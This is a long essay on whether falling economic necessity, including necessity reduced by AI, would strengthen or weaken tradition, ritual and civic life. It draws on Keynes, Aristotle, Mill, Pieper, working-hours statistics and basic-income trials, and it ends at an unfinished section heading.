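# Abundance, declining work and the future of tradition, ritual and community

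## What falling economic necessity means

Economic necessity is the need to work, or to depend on someone who works, in order to have food, housing and other basics. For most of history it has done much to determine where people settle, whom they marry and whose help they ask for in a bad year. Machines have been reducing it for two centuries. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led economists and philosophers to ask what would remain of communal life if it disappeared. Some expect people to turn to friendship, worship, craft and study once they are free to. Others think communities and religions depend on need and work and would weaken without them.

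In this debate, a tradition is a practice or belief that one generation passes to the next and that people follow partly because their predecessors did. A ritual is a prescribed, repeated action whose form matters to the people who perform it, beyond any practical effect. A civic association is a voluntary group outside family, state and business, such as a congregation, a lodge or a sports club. These categories overlap. For example, a village choir is an association, and its carol service on the same night each December is a tradition. The order of that service is a ritual, which nobody would rearrange to save time.

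### Four conditions under one name

"Not having to work" can mean several quite different things, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different ones in mind.

| Condition | Where the income comes from | Does anyone still need the person's work? | Who has lived in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours in a job | Wages | Yes | Most employees in rich countries, compared with 1930 |
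| Secure income without a job | A pension, property or the state | Often, but the person can decline | Retired people, heirs |
| Unemployment | Benefits, savings or relatives, usually less than the old wage | No employer is paying for it | People who want a job and lack one |
| No human effort is useful | Whatever share of the machines' output people receive | No | Nobody so far |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the last of these the post-instrumental condition.

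Unemployment is the easiest form of declining work to study, and probably the most misleading guide to the other forms. A person who loses a job loses the wage and the daily role together, against their will, while their neighbours keep working. If that person then withdraws from the church or the football club, the cause could be poverty, shame, empty days or all three. Of these, only the empty days would recur in a rich society without jobs.

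Evidence about retirement points the other way. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) cites British surveys from 2011 to 2015 in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The average was 7.8 at age 65 and 7.85 at 70, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, by the economist Betsey Stevenson, cites research in which lower-income workers felt more meaning and purpose once they had retired. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks in general.) But retired people have usually expected their freedom for decades and saved for it, and nobody thinks less of them for it, so a man of 25 with the same income and free time would be in a different position.

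Stevenson also points to women whom custom kept out of paid work and who found meaning in relationships and community life. They are a useful but odd case, because most of them depended on a husband's wage, so economic necessity still affected them indirectly.

Findings about shorter hours are hard to extrapolate to a life without work. Somebody who goes from 40 hours a week to 30 keeps their colleagues, their pay and an answer to "what do you do?", so a good result from cutting those ten hours is weak evidence about cutting the remaining thirty. Human effort has also still been useful in every condition people have lived in. A pensioner can mind the grandchildren or keep the chapel's accounts, and somebody would be worse off if the pensioner stopped. The number of people who stop working matters too. When one member of a choir stops working, rehearsals stay on Thursday evening because everyone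 else has a job. If nobody had a job, the whole timetable and the expectations attached to it would be open to change.

### Keynes's forecast and its record

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known prediction of falling necessity in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Depression was setting in. He treated the slump as a temporary maladjustment and projected existing growth rates forward. Capital was growing at perhaps 2 per cent a year, which multiplies it about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year. At those rates, the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher by 2030. If there were no important wars or population growth, humanity would have solved its economic problem, or have the solution in sight. Keynes felt both hope and dread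 about what people would do with the resulting leisure.

The income half of Keynes's forecast has held up well, despite a world war. In Crafts's figures, British real output per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level. A country on course for a fourfold rise over the century would have reached about 3.0 times its starting level by then, and one on course for an eightfold rise about 5.3 times, so Britain was close to the top of the range. Starting from a slump year exaggerates the growth, although Crafts partly corrects for this by using five-year averages. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, a retrospective that borrows Keynes's title, Bibow (2024) judges America and Western Europe together to be "more than four to eight times richer" than in 1930.

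Working hours, however, have not fallen nearly as far as forecast. A fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year, less than a third of the 2,500 or so that British men worked in 1931. By 2011 they worked 1,840, a fall of roughly a quarter. In the United States, Crafts reports, men aged 25 to 54 averaged 44.7 hours of paid work a week in 1930 and 40.1 in 1970, while women of the same ages went from 10.1 to 15.7. The combined average for a man and a woman therefore rose slightly, from 54.8 hours to 55.8.

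Working hours have changed little in recent decades. American workers averaged 1,882 hours a year in 1985 and 1,822 in 2016, while British workers averaged 1,613 and 1,541, according to *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table of OECD data from the Japanese labour institute JILPT. OECD data for 2023 put the British average at 1,524. These British figures are lower than Crafts's because they include women and part-timers. Private-sector jobs in the United States averaged 34.4 hours a week in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

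Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) joins a series on full-time production workers, which ends in 1938, to one on all workers, which begins in 1950. Part of any drop between those years may therefore come from the change in who is counted. Adjusting for that change would not bring the figure anywhere near fifteen hours a week.

In Keynes's defence, he may not have expected a fifteen-hour week to be the general norm by 2030. Bibow doubts that he did, and the wording supports that doubt. Keynes gave the figure when writing about people who would be restless with nothing to do. He proposed to share the remaining work among them, and guessed that three hours a day would be enough to keep them content "for many ages to come".

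Crafts defends Keynes's forecast by measuring free time over a whole life. A man of 20 in 1931 could expect fewer than five years of retirement; a man of 20 in 2011 could expect more than sixteen. Between those years, lifetime waking hours free from paid work rose by 58 per cent. Crafts calculates that Keynes's forecast implied a rise of 53 per cent, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw. About 70 per cent of the actual increase came after retirement. In terms of the table above, Britain got some shorter hours and a great deal of secure income without a job, most of it in old age. The result is weaker when housework is excluded from free time, because leisure rose by only about 42 per cent, against the roughly 56 per cent that Keynes might have expected. Crafts also admits that the 1931 figure for men's housework is an educated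 guess.

### Why hours fell so little

Higher wages have two opposing effects on how much people work. They make people richer, so people can afford more free time, which economists call the income effect. They also mean that workers give up more pay for each hour they take off, which encourages them to work more. This is called the substitution effect.

Suppose a worker earns £10 an hour for 40 hours a week, or £400, and the wage then doubles to £20. If a flat tax of £400 a week arrived with the raise, 40 hours would still leave £400, but each extra hour would bring in £20 instead of £10. The worker might then work 46 hours, and those six additional hours are the substitution effect. If the tax were then abolished, the worker would have £400 a week more, and an hour off would still mean giving up £20. The worker might spend some of the new money on free time, cutting the week from 46 hours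 to 36, and those ten hours are the income effect. Overall, the week has shrunk by four hours and pay has risen from £400 to £720. Twenty hours would have been enough to keep the old income.

The figures of 46 and 36 are invented, and a worker with other tastes would choose differently. Crafts notes that we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Keynes implicitly assumed that the income effect would be much larger than the substitution effect, but it has been only slightly larger.

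The change in who works longest fits a strong substitution effect. On Crafts's figures, British men with little education did 356 minutes of paid work a day in 1974, averaged over the whole week, while highly educated men did 320. By 2014 the first group did 318 minutes and the second 332. The Irish Times (2025) quotes the Harvard economist Richard Freeman as saying that the poor used to work longer than the rich but no longer do. People who lose the most pay by taking time off now take less of it. The substitution effect would produce that pattern, but so would more interesting jobs at the top or fiercer competition for them.

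Pay cannot be the whole explanation, because countries with similar productivity have made different choices about working hours. Between 1995 and 2016, annual hours fell by about 9 per cent in Germany and 3 per cent in the United States, according to JILPT. Bibow attributes the gap between America and Western Europe partly to Europe's stronger welfare states and labour protections. Crafts adds that people have been working in middle age to pay for longer retirements, a reason that applies almost everywhere. A British man retiring at 65 in 2011 needed about 1.6 times the savings of his 1931 counterpart to live at a given standard until he died.

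A century of rising wages may understate how much people would cut their hours if money came to them without work. Higher wages make people richer, but they also raise the price of an hour off. An unconditional pension or basic income, like abolishing the tax in the example, makes people richer without changing that price. If machines pushed the wage for human labour towards zero, an hour off would cost almost nothing in lost pay, and both effects would favour leisure for anyone with a secure income.

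### Absolute and relative needs

Keynes based his expectation that people would have enough on a distinction between absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs whatever others have. A warm room, for example, is just as warm if the neighbours have one too. People feel relative needs only to the extent that meeting those needs raises them above others. Keynes conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise as people in general have more, but he thought absolute needs could be met, perhaps soon.

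Economists call the objects of the second sort relative goods, which people value because others lack them. If every income on a street rises eightfold, every household can afford good heating, but only one can have the best house. Land, status and other people's attention would therefore still be scarce in a post-scarcity society, in which everyone can have the basics and most ordinary goods with little or no human labour. Bibow thinks that relative needs could keep people working more or less for ever, and that commercial leisure makes this worse because people now try to keep up with each other's holidays and entertainment too.

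People may have reasons other than rivalry to keep striving. Crafts lists the arrival of new goods among the explanations for Keynes's failed forecast, and some of these goods meet absolute needs that nobody could have acted on in 1930. A patient wants a cancer treatment regardless of who else has it. Invention can keep adding to the list of needs that Keynes hoped would be met.

Stevenson's data raise a similar doubt. Both across and within countries, each doubling of income is associated with about the same increase in life satisfaction, and Stevenson finds no clear point at which the gains stop. People in rich countries are on average more satisfied than people in poor ones, which would not be the case if only rank among one's compatriots mattered. These are correlations, and the United States does not fit them well, because satisfaction there stagnated in the late twentieth century while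 incomes grew. Still, they count against the idea that rich countries long ago passed an income level at which absolute needs were nearly met.

### AI and employment in late 2026

AI systems became much more capable during 2026 and now do a good deal of skilled office and software work, but mass joblessness has not followed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put American unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier.

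That fall makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it was. Over the twelve months the number of unemployed people dropped by about 913,000, but the number with jobs also dropped, by 123,000, so the labour force shrank by about a million. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, adds the same caveat to the low rate. There is little sign in the figures that AI was driving people to give up looking for work. The bureau counts as "discouraged" those who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. In November there were 328,000 of them, fewer than in October, compared with some 164 million people at work. The share of adults in the labour force had also barely moved since January. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping to add manufacturing jobs.

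Britain is in a similar position, with more trouble among the young. Unemployment was 4.6 per cent between July and September, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026), which repeats an official warning that survey changes make short-term movements less certain. Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026) reports that the share of people in work rose slightly over the year, from 75.1 to 75.4 per cent. But about a million young people were in neither work nor education, and hospitality and retail, where many find their first job, had lost 140,000 posts in a year. Work such as waiting at tables is not what AI does best, and the smaller firms behind most of the fall in vacancies cite labour costs, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Labour market overview, UK* (2026). A smaller effect of AI on first jobs in offices could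 easily go unnoticed in these totals.

AI has not yet made the ordinary employee richer. American hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent over the year, while Rainey notes that prices rose by 3.7 per cent. Whether capable machines bring people a secure income or only unemployment depends on who receives the income they generate, and Stevenson regards this question of distribution as perhaps the central problem. Britain's experience between 1760 and 1840 is a discouraging precedent. Output per head grew while real wages hardly rose, and a typical person born as the new technology was taking off had finished working before people like them gained anything from it.

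## The argument that freed people turn to community, worship, craft and study

Suppose a society shares out the machines' output so that everyone has a secure income. The hopeful view is that its members would give their freed time to friendship, worship, craft and study. Philosophers and economists have defended versions of this view since antiquity, and the argument usually rests on four premises:

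1. Earning a living takes time and attention away from better things.
2. People can have enough of what money buys.
3. People value fellowship, worship, making and understanding for their own sake.
4. People have the skills and institutions to pursue these things.

The argument that people would gain from a decline in work depends on the claim that work crowds out better things. But a nurse may have their closest friends on the ward and do their most skilled work there. Losing the job would free forty hours a week and remove much of the friendship and skilled work that might have filled them.

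The argument has to assume that people's wants can be satisfied in order to conclude that they will stop working once they can afford to. This assumption matters most while wages are good. If human labour earned nothing, people would be free of it even if they still wanted a second house, although they might spend their free time competing for land and status.

People who value singing for its own sake will go on singing after it stops being useful to them, so a choir whose members come for the music should survive abundance better than one whose members come to meet customers. But someone can love choral singing and still prefer television on most evenings. The argument therefore holds only if people value activities like this more than the easier things they could do at the same time.

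People need skills and institutions, as well as free time, to turn a wish for community, worship, craft or study into a practice. Someone who wants to sing four-part harmony has to have learned how, and also needs a room, a conductor and other singers.

Someone can think that community, worship, craft and study are the best use of people's freedom while doubting that people would choose them. The writers below differ in how much they are predicting this way of life and how much they are recommending it.

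### Aristotle and Mill on what leisure is for

Aristotle's word for leisure was *scholē*, from which English gets "school". A common Greek word for business, *ascholia*, literally means "lack of leisure". In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that we are busy so that we can have leisure, just as we make war so that we can live in peace. Leisure in this sense is for activities worth doing in themselves, unlike rest, which prepares people for more work. In the *Politics* Aristotle rules out amusement as the main activity of leisure, because it would be absurd to work all one's life in order to play. He ranks contemplation highest but also includes music, which fathers had their sons learn although it was no use in business.

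Aristotle thought people had to learn how to be at leisure, an early version of the worry that people freed from work may lack the skills to use their time well. He observed that the Spartans did well while they were fighting but declined once they had won an empire, because they had trained only for war.

Aristotle also offered some evidence that free people turn to study. He wrote in the *Metaphysics* that mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure. The example is weaker than it looks because the priests were a small trained class with temples to work in. Herodotus also gave a rival account, in which geometry began with a practical need to measure fields after the Nile had flooded.

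Aristotle's ideal of leisure was meant for citizens and depended on slaves. He remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Automation would remove the objection that his ideal requires slavery, but it would not show that the ideal suits everyone, since Aristotle never expected most people to live by it.

Economists before John Stuart Mill dreaded the "stationary state", in which capital and population stop growing. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill expected it to be a considerable improvement. He disliked a society of "trampling, crushing, elbowing", and thought the "Art of Living" was more likely to improve once minds "ceased to be engrossed by the art of getting on". On this view, money-making occupies people's minds even when they are not at work.

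Mill did not expect wealth by itself to satisfy anyone. In the best state, he wrote, no one is poor and no one wants to be richer. He hoped to reach that state through smaller families, a limit on what any person could inherit, and education. Until the "better minds" had educated the rest, he preferred the struggle for riches to letting people "rust and stagnate", because he thought coarse minds need coarse stimuli. This is plainly snobbish, but it also implies something serious, that people would stagnate if they gained free time before they were educated.

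Mill was also less communal than he can easily be made to seem, and the chapter does not mention worship. He imagined well-paid labourers alongside a larger leisured class than existed in his day, whose members would set an example in the "graces of life". He thought the most populous countries already had all the density that social life required, and he feared losing solitude, which he considered essential to any depth of character.

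### Morris on pleasure in work

The designer and socialist William Morris thought that only bad work gets in the way of better things. In the lecture *Useful Work versus Useless Toil* (1884), he named three hopes that make work worth doing: the hope of rest afterwards, of a product worth having, and of pleasure in the work itself. In an 1889 review of Edward Bellamy's utopian novel *Looking Backward*, he argued for minimising the pain in labour rather than the amount of labour.

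In William Morris's utopian novel *News from Nowhere* (1890), people do enjoyable work by hand and leave irksome work to machines. Nobody is paid. When a visitor from the nineteenth century asks why people work, he learns that some of them worry there will not be enough work to do.

Aristotle thought a craftsman's life left no room for virtue, so he would have found Morris's version of the hopeful argument baffling. But Morris's version assumes less about human nature, since people who have spent their lives making and mending would carry on doing so and would not have to become philosophers. The people in his novel, though, also eat the food they grow and walk on the roads they repair. The hope of a product worth having is harder to sustain when a machine could supply the same product at once, and Morris's utopians avoid that difficulty only because they have agreed not to use machines for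 pleasant work.

### Whether leisure needs religion

*News from Nowhere* ends with a haymaking feast in a village church that the villagers have decorated with flowers. They have come to eat, not to worship. The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper argued that a feast is impossible without worship.

In *Leisure, the Basis of Culture*, Pieper treated leisure as a state of mind, receptive and at peace with the world. Free time is only an opportunity for it. A holiday that people take to come back refreshed still belongs to the world of work. They leave that world most completely at a festival, where they use up time and goods without seeking anything in return. To celebrate is to affirm that the world is good, and for Pieper the fullest way to affirm this is to praise the god who made it. He concluded that leisure is rooted in worship.

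The English title of Pieper's book obscures the role of worship in his argument. The Gibbons Institute's *Cult* points out that the German title is *Muße und Kult*, "leisure and cult", where "cult" means divine worship. English readers often think he argues that leisure produces culture. On the institute's reading, he thought leisure and culture sustain each other and that both must be rooted in worship.

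If leisure depends on worship, abundance does very little to create it. A poor village that keeps its feast days would have leisure that a rich, secular city lacks, however much time off the city's residents have. An essay on Pieper in The Conservative similarly argues that modern society can afford leisure but replaces it where possible with "mere entertainment".

The step from gladness to worship in Pieper's argument is doubtful. People who believe in no creator hold weddings, birthdays and harvest suppers, and seem to celebrate them sincerely. Pieper thought that celebrations cut off from worship become contrived, and some plainly do. But to show that they all eventually do, he would need a long record of failed secular festivals, which a theological argument cannot provide. Showing that every festival began in worship would not be enough either, because something that began in religion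 can continue without it, as many universities have.

The historian and Keynes biographer Robert Skidelsky and his son Edward, a philosopher, gave a largely secular version of this argument in *How Much Is Enough?* (2012). They listed seven basic goods that make up a good life: health, security, respect, personality (roughly, the freedom to shape one's own life), harmony with nature, friendship and leisure. By leisure they meant, much as Aristotle did, activity done for its own sake, so a paid violinist who would play for free is at leisure on stage. They blamed capitalism for inflaming wants that might otherwise be satisfied. They thought people would have enough only if policy changed, and their proposals included a basic income, a tax on consumption and curbs on advertising.

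The Skidelskys leave religion out of their seven goods, but near the end of the book they doubt that a society with no religious impulse at all could rouse itself to pursue the common good. This leaves them closer to Pieper than their list suggests. They think a person can have a good life without worship, but are not confident that a whole society would organise itself around such lives without something like it. Their doubt is about motivation, so a secular society that shortened its working week and filled its choirs would count against it, whereas no survey could settle Pieper's claim about what leisure is.

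### What Keynes hoped and feared

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes hoped that people would return to the surest "principles of religion and traditional virtue". He named these principles: avarice is a vice, usury is a misdemeanour, the love of money is detestable, and the wise take least thought for tomorrow. Keynes was an atheist, and none of them requires belief in God or attendance at a service, so he was not necessarily predicting that more people would go to church.

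Keynes expected the change for an economic reason. He argued that societies honour money-making because it helps to accumulate capital, and that they could stop once accumulation no longer mattered much. They would then see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". For at least another hundred years, however, avarice and usury would have to remain "our gods". Keynes did not explain how people would still know how to live otherwise after that century. His reasoning also concerns only whom people admire, so it does not show that they would join a choir or a congregation once they stopped admiring millionaires.

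Keynes wanted enjoyment of the present to replace avarice. He contrasted this enjoyment with "purposiveness", which means caring more about the remote results of an action than about its own quality. The purposive man, he joked, does not love his cat, only the cat's kittens, and them only for the sake of their kittens. Keynes suspected that the hope of immortality came from the same habit of mind. As support, he pointed to what he saw as a particular fondness for compound interest in the "race" that had brought this hope into religion. Milne (2023), in *Keynes and the Otium of the Masses* (*otium* is Latin for leisure), reads the remark as antisemitic and also finds it false, since Jews did not invent compound interest and the Torah does not mention an afterlife. Even without the slur, Keynes was taking from religion only what suited him, which included the lilies of the field that "toil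 not" but excluded heaven.

Keynes valued custom more than belief. He wrote that filling one's time would be "a fearful problem" for an ordinary person, especially one who no longer had roots "in the soil or in custom" or in the conventions of a traditional society. On this view, tradition helps make leisure bearable. That is hard to reconcile with his optimism, because the industrial growth he expected to bring leisure was also drawing people away from the land and its customs. If both trends continued, each generation would have more free time than the last but would be less sure how to use it.

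One of the two groups he had in mind was the wives of well-to-do men in England and the United States, many of whom he thought had suffered a "nervous breakdown" after wealth took away their traditional tasks. Milne adds that addiction to tranquillisers later became widespread among such women. But they had also lacked careers and money of their own, so boredom from abundance is only one possible cause. Stevenson's example of women who found meaning outside paid work suggests that breakdown was far from universal.

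The other group was the rich, whom Keynes called "our advance guard". He thought most of them had "failed disastrously", specifically those with "an independent income but no associations or duties or ties". His complaint therefore does not cover a landowner who sits as a magistrate and runs the parish fête. It suggests that people rich enough not to work do badly when they lack such ties, which is a narrower claim than that idleness ruins people. It is also an impression, since Keynes gave no names or figures, and historians have left much fuller records of leisured classes than he drew on.

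Keynes felt sure that ordinary people would do better than the rich had, given "a little more experience". He also expected that it would "remain reasonable to be economically purposive for others" after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. He wrote little in the essay about how anyone would learn to live this way, although he saw the difficulty. He quoted the traditional epitaph of an old charwoman who looks forward to a heaven where psalms ring out and she has "nothing to do with the singing". Keynes replied that life would be tolerable only for those who do take part in the singing, and that few people can sing.

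Milne finds the missing part of the argument in Keynes's other writings and his public work. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote that, prejudice aside, the game of push-pin is worth as much as music and poetry, and that everybody can play push-pin while only a few enjoy poetry. Keynes thought only a few enjoyed poetry because nobody had taught the rest. During the Second World War he worked on a council, later the Arts Council, that paid for performances around Britain. "It is a new game we are teaching you to play," he told its audiences. He also wanted the state to pay for public ceremonies, because he thought people were communal by nature and needed occasions to share a feeling.

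Many people dislike the idea of a government teaching taste, and ask who would choose the canon. Milne replies on Keynes's behalf that somebody will teach it anyway, and that if the state doesn't, companies will train people to want whatever can be sold at a profit. Milne quotes Paul Mazur, a partner at Lehman Brothers, who wrote in 1928 of a community that "can be trained to desire change". The reply is partly right, since tastes do have to come from somewhere, but it gives no reason to think that most people would enjoy concerts if they were taught to.

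Milne believes the teaching has largely failed to happen, but his evidence is thin and includes one concert where the audience was old while young people queued outside a shoe shop. He concedes at the end that we may never know whether Keynes misjudged human nature or merely failed to educate the public of his day. That uncertainty weakens the whole hopeful argument, because it makes the claim about what people value very hard to test. If people with free time ignore music and worship, a defender can always say that they value these things but lack the training. A fair test would have to look at what people do when they have had both the training and the time.

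### How Anthropic states the hope

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has set out the hope at more length than most people who build the technology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a world in which AI has helped to defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. He then asked how people would find meaning "with AIs doing everything", a question he answered mostly in one paragraph.

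The argument begins with the point that a task does not become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this does not seem to bother them much. Amodei mentioned his own pleasure in swimming, video games and cycling up mountains, none of which earns him money. He added that "meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labor". People who want accomplishment could still spend years on a very difficult task, as people do now when they take up research, try to become Hollywood actors or found companies.

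The point about being outperformed is persuasive, at least for hobbies. But the argument depends more on the claim about relationships, which Amodei gave as an opinion, without evidence. His examples of long projects also don't show that people would work for years at something nobody else needed or watched, because a researcher hopes that somebody will use the result and an actor wants an audience. The bike ride is a closer match, but it takes an afternoon rather than years.

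Amodei also imagined hunter-gatherers looking ahead to modern society. They might have expected life without hunting and its religious rituals to be meaningless, and they would have been wrong. This is reassuring about meaning in general, but much less so for anyone who cares about particular traditions, because where hunting disappeared, its rituals often did too. People found other things to live for, though the example doesn't show whether any were as communal as the hunt.

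Amodei wrote that his section was short because of "a lack of clear answers", and he thought the economic problem harder than the problem of meaning. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalled having suggested that AI could contribute to "enormous advances" in several fields, including "work and meaning". That summary goes further than the earlier essay supports, since he had argued mainly that people could still find meaning without economically useful work and had not shown that they would find more of it.

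*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, expresses a broader hope. It says that AI could drive growth that lifts billions out of poverty, and that it can help people to understand each other and civilisation to become "wiser, stronger, more compassionate, more abundant, and more secure". It makes this conditional on humans keeping enough oversight of AI to correct its mistakes. It does not argue that abundance would make anyone more compassionate, though a document written mainly to train an AI model is perhaps the wrong place to look for that argument.

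Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents a framework for preparing workers and sharing AI's financial benefits broadly. Such policies could give people the secure income that the hopeful argument assumes. People would still need choirs and congregations to join, and the wish to join them. Aristotle and Keynes offer more on both points than Amodei does.

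## Where freed hours go

People spend much less of their lives working than they did in the nineteenth century, so there is some evidence about what they do with the freed time. In *Catching Up with the Economy* (1999), the economic historian and Nobel laureate Robert Fogel estimated how much work had declined in the United States and how much further it would decline by 2040. He used "earnwork" for activity aimed mainly at earning a living. "Volwork" was his term for what people do because they want to, even if it brings in some money.

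| Hours in a lifetime | About 1880 | About 1995 | About 2040 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary time | 225,900 | 298,500 | 321,900 |
| Earnwork | 182,100 | 122,400 | 75,900 |
| Volwork | 43,800 | 176,100 | 246,000 |

Discretionary time is what remains of the day after about ten hours for sleep, meals and washing. Earning a living took four-fifths of it in 1880 and two-fifths in 1995, and Fogel expected the share to fall below a quarter by 2040.

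Fogel calculated volwork by subtracting earnwork from discretionary time. He did not measure how people spent the remaining hours, so an hour of television counts the same as an hour of choir practice. His earnwork total of 122,400 hours presumably includes commuting and chores as well as paid work, because a man working the 1,730 hours a year that Fogel gives for 1995 would need 71 years to reach it.

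Volwork has risen fourfold since 1880, but the time people spend in company may not have risen as much. Fogel thought that Americans in 1875 had little to do in their free time except go to church on Sundays and carouse in bars, which are both social activities.

Fogel also wrote at length about "spiritual" goods, by which he meant goods without material form. He was not forecasting a religious revival. The goods he cared about most included self-esteem, discipline, a sense of community and a thirst for knowledge. He thought families pass these on mainly in early childhood, and very unequally. He rejected the idea that better material conditions are enough to bring spiritual improvement, and observed that rising incomes in the 1920s and 1930s had done more to increase sales of cars and refrigerators. His view is close to that of Mill, who also thought people needed an education before they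 could use their leisure well.

Men's working hours show no sign of the decline Fogel forecast. He expected the average working man's year to fall from 1,730 hours to 1,400 by 2040, or from 4.7 hours a day to 3.8, averaged over all seven days of the week. More than two-thirds of that period has passed, and employed men now work about 5.2 hours a day, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though its figure covers a slightly different group of men from Fogel's. Lifetime hours could still drop if people start work later and spend longer in retirement, as Crafts found in Britain.

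### When the working week gets shorter

How people spend their free time now does not reliably predict how they would spend more of it. Someone who watches television for half of her free time may use an extra free hour to see a friend. The marginal share of an activity is the change in the time people spend on it divided by the fall in their working time. If a woman works six hours less a week and gardens for three hours more, gardening has a marginal share of 50 per cent.

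It is hard to tell from long-run trends how people divide each freed hour among activities, because washing machines and television sets arrived while working hours were falling. Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh (2011), in *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time*, avoided this problem by studying two legal changes. Japan lowered its standard working week from 48 hours to 40 between 1988 and 1997, and Korea began moving from 44 hours to 40 in 2004. Employers had to pay extra for hours above the standard, which gave them a reason to cut those hours. Both countries ran large surveys in which people recorded their activities over two consecutive days. After adjusting for age, education and similar differences, Lee and colleagues found that the average adult in each country worked about 18 minutes less a day, with the largest falls on Saturdays.

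In Japan, about 12 of those 18 minutes went to leisure. Television accounted for 8 of the 12, or about 44 per cent of all the freed time, while friends, hobbies, sport and volunteering together accounted for about four. Most of the other six minutes or so went to sleep, meals and other personal care, and almost none to housework. Koreans spent the freed time on personal care, mainly washing and grooming. Their leisure time fell slightly, and they spent two minutes a day less eating with their families.

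The law may not explain all of these changes. Japanese leisure had already grown by about 30 minutes a day between 1976 and 1991, when working time hardly changed. In Korea, personal care rose by 44 minutes, more than twice the fall in work, which suggests that something else was changing too. *A Gift of Time* (Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh, 2012) therefore compared groups in which many people had worked just above the new limit with groups in which few had. In Japan, the more exposed groups cut their work more than the others only in the decade of the reform, as expected if the law was responsible. Workers there used nearly all the freed time for leisure or personal care, while those in Korea also did some more housework.

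Lee and colleagues do not report what happened to friendship or worship. The list of activities in the Japanese diaries included social life and volunteering but not religion, and they single out only television in their results.

France's cut in the working week from 39 hours to 35 offers more direct evidence on friendship. Saffer and Lamiraud (2008), in *The Effect of Hours of Work on Social Interaction*, found that the law reduced working time but found no evidence that people spent the extra hours on social interaction. Education mattered more than working hours. Better-educated people took part more in membership groups but visited relatives and friends less.

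Employers have also tried a four-day week without cutting pay. The largest study, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025), followed 2,896 employees in 141 organisations across six countries through six-month trials. Average weekly hours fell from 39.2 to 34.0 and hardly changed in 12 control companies, according to Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved. But these measures of how people felt don't show what they did on the fifth day.

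*The Four Day Week* (Schor, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first of these trials, using surveys of 495 employees before and after. The employees worked six hours a week less. They spent 25 minutes more on hobbies, 24 minutes more on exercise and 9 minutes more on volunteering, the last equal to 2.5 per cent of the time freed. On the day off, they reported 4.9 hours of leisure, 3.5 of housework and care, and 2.6 of personal maintenance. The report gives no figure for worship.

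The nine-minute gain is small and uncertain. The companies had volunteered, more than half had ten employees or fewer, and this early report had no control group. One trial began in February and the other in April, so the second survey came in late summer or autumn, when people may exercise more anyway. Reviewers of the larger study's first draft raised this seasonal problem in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*, and one added that employees hoping to keep their day off had a reason to give favourable answers.

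### Income that does not depend on a job

Trials of unconditional cash let people choose whether to work less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, reports on an American trial that randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 to a control group that received $50 a month. In the 2024 version of the results, recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group.

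*NBER Working Paper*, OpenResearch's summary of its own trial, reports that leisure increased most, with smaller increases in time spent on transport and managing finances. It treats leisure as a single category, so it doesn't distinguish an evening with friends from an evening alone. Single parents worked 2.8 fewer hours a week, while other recipients showed no statistically significant change, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

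In Germany, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, and DW reports that 1,580 others formed the control group. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found no significant cut in working hours, so the trial reveals little about how people use freed time. Recipients did give almost 8 per cent of the money, nearly €100 a month, to charity or to family and friends. Some of that giving probably strengthened ties that extra hours alone would not have.

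Both trials probably understate what a permanent income would do. Someone who will need a job in three years has good reason to keep the one they have. The recipients' friends and neighbours were still at work, so anyone who took time off had fewer people to spend it with.

Lottery prizes are closer to a permanent income, and chance decides who gets them. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish lottery players who had won different amounts. Winning reduced a player's annual earnings by about 1.1 per cent of the prize. Someone who won a million kronor would therefore earn about 11,000 kronor less a year, a much smaller drop than if they had stopped working.

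*Fortunate Families?* (2023), a later study of Swedish lottery players by several of the same economists, found that men who won larger prizes became more likely to marry and less likely to divorce. Women who won larger prizes became more likely to divorce in the first few years. Money can evidently change people's closest ties, though a divorce that a woman could not previously afford may be a gain for her. The researchers used official registers, which record marriages but not friendships or church attendance, so these studies did not measure wider social life.

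### Dividing twenty-five freed hours

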